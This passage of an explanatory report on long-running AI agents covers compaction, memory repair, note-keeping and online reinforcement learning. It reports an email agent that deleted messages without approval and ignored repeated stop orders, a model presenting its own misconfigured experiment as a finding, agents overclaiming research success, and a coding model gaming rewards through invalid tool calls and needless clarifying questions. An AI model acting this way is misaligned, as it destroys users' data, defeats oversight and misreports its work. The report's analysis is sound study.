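Finally, the formula assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To separate carrying out a long task from planning it, they used a trivial task that required no plan or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it had to look up the numbers for the words it was given and add them to a running total.

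Accuracy on each step fell as the number of turns grew, even in models that had been almost perfect at the start. Both the longer context and the model's own past mistakes contributed to the decline. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors.

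The likely reason is the models' tendency to continue patterns, which can also keep a game-playing agent walking into a wall. Larger models were better at the task overall but still showed the effect. Models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show it, and they could also carry out many more steps in one turn.

This is encouraging, since the leading models of 2026 can all reason before they answer. But adding numbers is much simpler than judging whether a plan still makes sense, so the result may not carry over. For newer models such as Opus 4.6, the evidence is indirect. Froger and colleagues found that summaries worked better than long raw histories, which would fit a tendency to imitate past errors, but their experiment didn't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of length. Their agents also reused flawed scripts, but this doesn't require a tendency to imitate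 errors, because an agent only has to trust a file that it finds.

If earlier errors make later ones more likely, the 90% figure is too high. Suppose the mistakes left in an agent's history double both its error rate and the time it needs for a repair. The share of sound time then falls from 90% to 68%. A fresh session can break this pattern because it starts without the old transcript, and so can a reviewer who sees only the latest change. Anthropic's early harness and Sumner's reviewers both had this advantage, though Anthropic introduced its resets for a different reason. Neither method removes a mistake that has already reached the progress file. If session 12 marks the login page as working when it doesn't, session 13 inherits the false note and will find the fault only if it tries to log in.

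## An email assistant that forgot an instruction and deleted messages

When a coding agent acts on a false note, Git usually still holds the earlier version of the files, but an email assistant may have no similar backup. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and it started deleting them without her approval.

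### What happened in Yue's inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, which Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) describes as an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own hardware. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the first thing OpenClaw's website offers is clearing the user's inbox. Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone.

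She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison reproduces, she explains that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

Her screenshot covers the next few minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands was to trash every message in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. It carried on, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

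Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Gizmodo reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some or all of them.

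Yue blamed the lost instruction, but that explanation may be incomplete. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and said afterwards that she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her three orders to stop, because she sent them after it happened. The harness may have held her messages until the current run ended, as an event inbox would. An emergency stop should therefore act directly on the harness, so that it works whatever the model is doing.

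### How a summary loses a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. The agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction, and the harness summarised the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted message such as "continue" then restarted the work without authorising any deletion.

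In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept Yue's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted mail in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule right after the summary, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the rule was the larger problem, but the model sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context window.

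In a broader test, the summaries kept on average 17% of such rules. With a history of 10,000 tokens, some models kept about 90% of the rules in one type of conversation, but the share fell as the history grew. This fits Yue's experience, because a toy inbox produces a short history and may never trigger compaction. Telling the model that a rule was important helped only somewhat. For example, it raised the share of rules kept from 24% to 38% for one combination of model and summary prompt.

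Stronger models also lose rules, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They gave agents long software tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

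The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. A coding agent can also recover much of its goal by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the transcript. Forcing earlier compaction hardly changed the task scores of the two models with million-token windows, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice that rules had disappeared.

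### Keeping rules outside the transcript

The first fault in Yue's case was that a standing rule existed only in text that the harness was going to summarise. Wang and colleagues tested a simple remedy. A small model reads each message from the user and copies any standing rule into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every new summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules. The researchers then asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is close to chance, and 93 to 96% with the list. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

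The list still misses some rules, and somebody has to remove rules that no longer apply. If Yue had approved ten deletions, the agent would have to determine whether "don't act until I tell you to" still covered the eleventh. A list that only grows will eventually contain contradictions, and a cautious agent will keep asking about matters the user settled months ago.

The model can also disregard the list. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which agents went against users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had retrieved them. After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. The saved rule is less likely to be lost in compaction than her original message was, but the model could still disregard it.

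A stricter remedy is to enforce the rule in the harness, so that the delete tool cannot run without the owner's approval. The messages will then still be there even if the model forgets the rule. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough, though she would have had to delete the messages herself or grant further access later. Software can also enforce only rules it can check. It can easily check whether the owner has approved a deletion, but a rule such as "don't bother my clients with trivial questions" depends on the model's judgement.

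### Undoing, delaying or asking first

The second fault was that the agent could do damage faster than Yue could stop it, and there was no sure way to undo the damage. A designer can make destructive actions reversible, delay them, or require approval for them.

A message moved to the trash can be restored for as long as the mail service keeps it there. Keeping deleted messages uses some storage, and it also preserves confidential messages that the owner wanted gone. Other actions can't be fully undone. A payment can be refunded, and the sender of an email can apologize, but the recipient has still read the email. Ding and colleagues cite SagaLLM, a system that borrows the idea of compensation from databases. When the system can't undo a step, it takes a further step to counteract it.

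A delay gives someone time to step in. If the harness holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, the owner can cancel a bad one, but urgent replies go out late. The delay also helps only if somebody is watching. An always-on agent may write an email at three in the morning, and the delay would then have to last until the owner wakes up.

Approval costs attention. Suppose that it takes the owner ten seconds to approve a deletion, and that the agent would otherwise delete one wrong message in 500. If a wrong deletion takes an hour to put right, skipping approval costs on average

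3,600 / 500 = 7.2 seconds per message

which is less than the ten seconds that asking takes. If the message is gone for good and replacing its contents takes 20 hours, the average cost is 144 seconds, and asking is well worth it. A reliable undo can therefore replace many requests for approval.

This calculation treats mistakes as isolated, but Yue's agent repeated the same mistake in a loop. A limit on the number of actions would contain that kind of failure. If the agent needs approval after every 20 deletions, it can delete at most 20 messages by mistake before the owner has a chance to stop it. But deleting 2,000 messages would then take 100 approvals, and the owner may stop reading the requests after the first few.

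OpenClaw has since added protections. The release notes for *v2026.10.1* (2026) list full backups, and the documentation has pages on policy as code and versioned state. But a backup of the agent's own files would not restore mail it had deleted from a server.

### Six questions about one permission

A rule in a permanent store can cause trouble of its own if it is out of date or applies to something else. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item. Suppose that on 3 March a user allows her assistant to trash old newsletters in her private mailbox. A well-kept record of this permission would answer the questions as follows:

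| Question | What it asks | Answer for this permission |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What entitles the record to influence an action? | The user's message of 3 March, until she withdraws it |
| Scope | Which people, tasks, tools and times does it cover? | Newsletters in her private mailbox, not her work mailbox |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or give way to a newer record? | It expires after six months, and only she can renew it |
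| Provenance | Where did it come from, and what has happened to it since? | The harness copied it word for word from her message |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo what followed from it? | A log links it to every message trashed under it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy that allows deletion, so it needs stricter checks than a preference |

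Many agents would store only a note such as "user is fine with deleting newsletters". That note doesn't identify the mailbox, so the agent may apply it to her work account. Slashdot mentions that Yue's agent may have made a similar mistake by falling back on its behaviour in the toy inbox.

An agent can easily lose the limits on how a record may be used when it merges memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the restrictions its source had placed on it. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Permissions can also widen gradually. In one of the survey's examples, an agent comes, over many purchases, to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to skip the confirmation.

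An agent needs to be able to change its memory because true records can become false. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another test in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory, while agents that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. If the user cancels her permission in May but the March record remains, a search for "newsletters" can return both the permission and the cancellation.

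### When a false record has spread

Withdrawing a record is simple only while nothing else depends on it. Suppose an accountant writes to the owner of a small firm that she no longer needs paper copies of the invoices, and the firm's assistant misses the word "paper".

| Date | What the assistant does | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Saves a note: "accountant no longer needs invoices" | The misread email |
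| 8 March | Writes a monthly summary that includes this claim | The note and 60 other notes |
| 15 March | Adopts a routine: trash each new invoice after filing the payment | The summary |
| 15 March to 15 May | Trashes about 60 invoices | The routine |
| 20 April | Tells a supplier to stop sending invoices | The summary |

In mid-May the owner notices the mistake and corrects the note. The next morning the assistant trashes another invoice, because the routine never refers back to the note. If the assistant has doubts and searches its memory, it finds the summary and the routine. These look like two sources for the same claim, but both come from one misread email.

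A full repair has to deal with every consequence of the false claim. Somebody has to rewrite the summary without that claim while keeping what came from the other 60 notes, then cancel the routine and send the supplier a second email. If the mail service empties the trash after 30 days, about half the invoices are gone and the firm must request new copies.

Restoring the whole memory to its state on 1 March would be quicker, but it would erase two and a half months of correct notes. It could also bring back permissions that the owner had since withdrawn. And it would do nothing about the invoices or the supplier.

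Ding and colleagues describe a more selective method. When a source record turns out to be wrong, the system immediately withdraws everything derived from it, then checks each item and restores only those that are still valid. In the example, the routine would stop on the day of the correction. The system must have recorded which items came from which for this to work, and ordinary summaries don't preserve those links. Such a record would also help settle who is responsible. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who wants end-to-end audits of an agent's actions so that companies can't simply blame the algorithm.

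Keeping these links takes storage and can conflict with privacy. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of what the agent did, but it preserves information that a user has asked the system to forget. Outsiders can also plant harmful records in an agent's memory, and these may take effect long after the conversation that introduced them.

### How little of the research deals with repair

The survey by Ding and colleagues shows how much more attention researchers have paid to storing information than to withdrawing it. They classified each of the 435 works by the operations it deals with, and one work can count under several:

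| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored items | 269 | 62% |
| Writing new items | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

Even 27 is an overestimate, because it combines three kinds of rollback. Some works cover restoring the agent's own records, some cover compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and some cover dealing with effects in the outside world, such as a payment. The firm with the missing invoices most needs the third kind, which is the rarest. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after stored state had gone wrong, or what resources it took.

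These counts cover one collection of papers, not the whole field, and a second coder agreed only partly with the classifications. But the shortage is probably real, since most of the search rounds deliberately looked for work on permissions, deletion and rollback. Rollback could be rare because most agents hold nothing worth restoring, and overwriting a wrong preference is enough. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable state, but argue that agents increasingly hold credentials, commitments and learned routines, where an error keeps causing harm until someone repairs it.

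They also built a small test, AOEP-v0, of whether memory systems keep track of such matters. Each episode is a series of events, such as a restart, a withdrawn permission, a request for deletion or a conflict between two people's instructions. At the end, a program queries the system about its state and checks the answers against fixed rules. The test gives two scores, because a single score would overrate a system that stores nothing and so can't leak anything. One score covers 15 things the system has to do, such as refusing a task whose permission has lapsed. The other covers 41 things that must not happen, such as a deleted address reappearing.

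| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program with the rules built in | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the full text | 7 each | 40 each |
| The researchers' own fact-extracting memory | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, a fact-extracting memory package | 3 | 36 |

Of the three full-text systems, one retrieved the latest events, one searched by meaning, and one put everything into the context window. All three got the same score, which suggests that retrieval wasn't the problem. They could detect from the text that a user had deleted something, but none kept a running record of which permissions were in force or which conflicts were unresolved. The fact-extracting systems did worse because they reduced each event to a short statement and lost the details of permission and origin.

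The comparison somewhat favors the reference program, which got full marks because the researchers had built the test's own rules into it. The other systems had no place to store several of the things the test covered. The language models that read the stored text were also small, with three to eight billion weights, and a leading model of December 2026 might work out the current permissions from the full text. Ding and colleagues call the test a pilot and say that researchers still need to add fields for permissions, deletions and sources to a fact-extracting memory and run the episodes again. Authority labels worked in the test of 49 combinations, which suggests that such fields would close at least part of the gap.

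## Agents that learn by keeping notes

A better record of permissions would prevent some mistakes, but to get better at its work, an agent has to learn from what it has done. The simplest method is for the agent to write down what worked and what didn't after each task, then read these notes before the next one. This counts as continual learning, even though the lessons are stored in a text file and the model's weights don't change.

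Notes have practical advantages over new weights. People can read and correct the notes, they take effect at once, and several agents can share them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method called ACE for writing such notes.

### How the playbook grows

ACE keeps a list of short entries, called a playbook, and puts it into the model's prompt at the start of each task. ACE divides the work into three roles, and one model can play all of them with different instructions. The Generator attempts the task. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong, over several rounds if necessary. The Curator turns these findings into new entries or changes to old ones, and an ordinary program merges them into the playbook.

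Suppose an agent has to count the songs in a user's music library. The music app returns 20 songs at a time, and the agent stops after the first 20. The answer is wrong, and the Reflector finds from the record that the app had more pages. The Curator adds an entry: "When listing items, keep requesting pages until one comes back empty." A week later, in a task involving the user's emails, the Generator fetches every page. This lesson could have helped Froger and colleagues' agents, some of whose scripts stopped after a fixed number of records.

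Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which tally how often the Generator marks the entry as helpful or misleading as it works. The program can filter out entries with a bad record. It also compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every change or only when the playbook outgrows the context window.

### What ACE gained

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code, and on two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, the model assigns items in company filings to 139 categories, and in Formula, it does calculations with financial data. ACE first built its playbook by going through training tasks up to five times. The researchers then froze the playbook and tested the model on new tasks. Every method in the table used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025.

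| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 69.6% |
| GEPA, which searches for a better prompt | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| ACE, without the correct answers | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| ACE, with the correct answers | 59.4% | 81.9% |

The last two rows differ in whether the Reflector could see the correct answers to the training tasks. Even without those answers, ACE did better than the two other methods, which both had them.

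An always-on agent has no separate training phase, so the more relevant test is to have the agent attempt each task and update its playbook before moving on to the next. Tested this way on AppWorld, ACE scored 59.5% when it started with a playbook from the training tasks and 56.1% when it started with an empty one. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-keeping method, scored 51.9%.

The method also helped newer and smaller models. GPT-5.1 rose from 54.2% to 65.8% on AppWorld's normal tasks, while the weaker Llama-3.3-70B improved by at most 2.4 points on FiNER. The researchers attribute Llama's small gain to weaker models writing poorer lessons. If they are right, better models should gain more from keeping notes, at least on tasks they don't already do well without notes.

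These benchmarks are closer to a new employee's first weeks than to years in a job. The AppWorld playbook came from only 90 training tasks, and the test tasks used the same kinds of apps. An assistant that looks after a mailbox for years would collect far more notes, and many would be about people, projects and programs that no longer matter.

### Why ACE edits its notes

When a model is given its old notes and asked to write a better version, it can discard most of their content. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse, and they observed it when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model achieved without notes.

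Each full rewrite can lose or alter any entry, just as repeated compaction can lose the details of a long game. With ACE, the Curator can add an entry about email without changing a word of the one about the music app. The researchers compared ACE with a version that rewrote the whole playbook. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the agent scored 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with rewriting and 70.3% with edits, so most of the gain depended on leaving old entries unchanged.

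Rewriting can also make notes too general. Methods that search for a good prompt often drift towards short advice, such as "write tests to check that the code behaves as expected". This is true but adds little for a capable model. The entry about pages is useful because it describes a specific pitfall.

Longer notes give the model more text to process. The model processed about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task with ACE's playbook, compared with 172,000 without it. However, the server could reuse stored results for 92% of ACE's tokens, so most of them needed little new computation.

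More detail doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues concede that some question-answering tasks do better with brief instructions, and that a number puzzle such as Game of 24 may need only one rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's procedure as one of many ways to keep notes. It has one agent improve the note-keeping method while another uses that method to write the notes. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The new method also needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher accuracy on the training tasks.

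### When a memory makes the agent worse

The survey by Ding and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of agents that learn from stored experience. In a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues (2026), the tasks share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. Several purpose-built memory systems did worse on it than leaving the recent history in the context window. In another 2026 result, which Ding and colleagues call the starkest, a language model kept consolidating its written memory. The memory helped at first, then helped less, and eventually made the agent perform worse than one with no memory. The damage grew with the amount written, and no single bad note caused it.

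A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if most notes are good. Suppose the most useful lessons come first, so that the benefit levels off at 15 percentage points, while each note also distracts the agent slightly and costs it 0.05 points. With n notes, the net effect on its success rate is

15 × (1 − e^(−n/50)) − 0.05n

| Notes | Net effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | +7.0 |
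| 100 | +8.0 |
| 200 | +4.7 |
| 300 | 0.0 |
| 400 | −5.0 |

The numbers are invented, but a test that ended at 100 notes would show a clear success and miss the later decline. ACE's benchmarks may have covered only the early part of such a curve, which could explain why its results differ from the survey's. ACE's edits also avoid some of the damage that repeated consolidation does. These results don't show how an ACE playbook would perform after several years.

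Part of the harm comes from notes that are irrelevant to the task. Ding and colleagues cite a lifelong learning benchmark in which rereading past attempts helped agents little, because irrelevant attempts took up the context. A search can easily return irrelevant notes, since a complaint about a late delivery resembles earlier complaints about late deliveries by other suppliers.

A note may also be relevant but too general. Say the agent that buys oak for the furniture workshop waits three weeks for a delivery in August, when the sawmill is closed for the holidays. It writes, "This supplier is slow, so order a month early." The workshop then ties up money in timber for the rest of the year. The early orders arrive on time, so the note seems to work. To find out that it is wrong, the agent would have to order late on purpose. A correct lesson can also become wrong when a program or a price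 list changes, and most systems that store skills don't retest them before use.

Finally, a summary may drop the detail that made the experience useful. Suppose a payment fails because the bank wants the invoice number without its leading zeros. If the agent writes down only "Check the invoice number before paying", next time it will check the number, find that it matches the invoice, and fail again.

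Several of the methods in the survey respond by letting old notes fade or by checking new ones before saving them. Ding and colleagues propose a stricter standard for any agent that learns. If its performance drops, someone should be able to find the note that caused the drop, withdraw it and reverse anything the agent derived from it. Most of the systems they reviewed haven't been shown to do this. ACE's separate, numbered entries make a bad note easier to find, but reversing what the agent derived from it is as hard as in the case of the missing invoices.

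### Learning without a verdict

All this depends on whether the agent can tell a success from a failure. In AppWorld it often can, because code that calls an app incorrectly produces an error message. That is probably why ACE lost only about two points there when the researchers withheld the correct answers. FiNER gives no such signal when the model puts a figure in the wrong category, so the model can keep making the same mistake while its notes record it as good practice.

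Zhang and colleagues measured this by having models answer FiNER's questions in sequence and update their notes without ever learning the correct answers:

| Model | No notes | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 63.6% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered all four models' scores, in one case by almost 11 points. ACE did better, but it still lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model used for its main results. When the same model could see the correct answer after each question, ACE raised its score to 76.7%.

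Most continuing work is closer to FiNER than to a coding test. An assistant that answers a client's email rarely finds out whether another reply would have been better. The client may take her business elsewhere three months later without saying why.

Even a reliable verdict after every task can be a slow teacher. Suppose a note such as "keep replies to clients under 100 words" raises the share of good outcomes from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs about

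(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

replies with the note and as many without it. If the agent has to judge the outcomes itself and is right only 80% of the time, the two rates will look like 56% and 62%, and it needs about 1,050 of each. An error message avoids this problem, since it can reveal the cause after a single failure. The calculation applies to advice whose value shows only in the results, which includes much of what an assistant would want to learn about dealing with people.

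### What Epoch AI found when models did its own work

More replies would eventually average out random errors of judgement. They wouldn't correct an agent that keeps misreading its results in the same way.

Epoch AI tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

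*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The company would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

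The Reflector also interprets results, and one of the October tasks shows how a false lesson could arise. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent with a playbook might have saved that finding and planned its next experiments around it, instead of noting that it should raise the limit and run the test again.

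In a separate test, agents had to invent an AI training technique as effective as one in a recent paper. At best, they achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

None of these tests involved a playbook, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from notes. Some evidence also suggests that playbooks can tolerate bad lessons. Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals while ACE learned FiNER with the correct answers available. Accuracy was 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, compared with 70.7% without notes. It fell below the no-notes level, to 66.7%, only when all the advice was harmful. But when every fifth lesson was harmful, the other four came from a Reflector that could see the correct answers and had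 not been told to give harmful advice. If a model misreads its results in the same way every time, its lessons may all be wrong in the same way.

It therefore helps if someone other than the agent decides what counts as a success. Ding and colleagues describe a method in which different agents carry out the tasks, another writes the lessons, and a lesson enters the memory only if enough agents agree. This catches one agent's mistakes but is less useful against mistakes they all make. An owner's corrections are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them if the owner corrects only one draft a week.

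### What can be written down

Notes work best for facts and rules that the model lacks. When ACE had the correct answers, its playbook of financial concepts and reporting rules raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score on Formula from 67.5% to 85.5%. On DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, notes from 1,000 practice cases raised the model's score from 75.2% to 90.2%. The patients in this test are synthetic, so the cases follow regularities that a few pages of notes can capture.

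Procedures also work well, as the AppWorld results show, because an entry can contain exact steps or even working code. They are less reliable outside the situation where the agent learned them. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which procedures often became tied to one role and stopped being useful elsewhere. They also report that searching for procedures by similarity of meaning ignores the order of the steps, and a procedure with its steps in the wrong order may be worse than none.

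There is weaker evidence that agents can learn preferences from notes. None of the benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues tested ACE measures this, and in the study of user corrections that Ding and colleagues describe, agents usually went against the corrections even after retrieving them. A preference such as "No meetings before ten" should be easy to learn from notes, because it fits on one line and the owner can confirm it in a second, but following a preference seems to be harder than writing it down.

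Skills that people can't fully put into words are the hardest to learn from notes. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked it to design a graphic. It still produced a crowded chart, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean and simple one. The designer could probably explain some of the choices, such as leaving out a second axis, but a rule like "don't include too much" doesn't define how much is too much.

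Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. That was five months ago, and newer models may do better. In *Slay the Spire*, notes helped Fable 5 much more than they helped Opus 4.8, so the ability to learn from notes is improving.

The limit of learning from notes is hard to pin down, because the next model may be able to use a lesson that the current one can't. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. The models started each task without notes from earlier tasks, so that ability must have come mainly from training, which changes the model's weights.

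## A code-completion model retrained from its users' choices

Most companies freeze a model's weights before they release it, and users then wait months for the next version. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut the wait to a few hours for some of its models. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Cursor released a version of Tab trained on its users' reactions.

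### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's rival product Copilot used a separate filter for this, which scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with reinforcement learning.

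Say a suggestion is worth showing if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model then gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor uses in practice also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code.

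Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and punished behaviour less likely. It works properly only with reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each new version, collects users' reactions to its suggestions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. So the model mainly learned not to make suggestions that users would reject.

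Acceptance is a rough measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone before accepting a good suggestion, the model is trained as if the suggestion were bad. With millions of users' reactions, these errors largely average out.

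### From single suggestions to whole tasks

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar method for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version only if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but simulating a user realistically is much harder than simulating a computer.

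Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the live training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied reply 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. Simulated practice remains important, and Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began deferring risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply,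 and changed the reward.

### What one user's week lacks

An agent that works for one person has far less to learn from than Tab does. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, although only some lead to a suggestion. An assistant that drafts 20 emails a day would need more than 4,500 years to draft that many.

Feedback on an always-on agent's work is also slower and harder to interpret. A programmer accepts or rejects a completion within seconds, and the reaction concerns that one suggestion, but a client may never react to an agent's email. Composer already has some of this delay. It usually gets a reaction within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between reactions. They also expect each reaction to be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result.

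Tab also has only one skill to maintain. Its users wouldn't notice if training on code edits made it worse at other tasks. An assistant that learns to write better emails still has to read contracts, book trains and obey its owner's rules about deleting messages.

Finally, Cursor can check each version centrally. Suppose users normally keep 80% of Composer's edits, and the 2.28% improvement raises this to 81.8%. Cursor would need about 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. It can collect them quickly, but a single programmer who received 20 edits a day would take two years to accumulate enough. In one programmer's data, a sudden fall in the number of edits, like the one that exposed Composer's clarifying questions, could also look like a quiet week.

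Pooling everyone's reactions solves these problems, but the model then doesn't learn from each user individually. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, the researcher Khurram Javed objects that he doesn't want to compete with 100,000 other people over what the model learns. He adds that simply training a model on one user's stream of data destroys much of what the model already knew.

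### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can lose an old skill when it trains on a new one, because both depend on the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a model with only two weights, a and b. The model scores how urgent an email is, giving an ordinary email from a client a score of a and an automatic receipt from a client a score of a + b.

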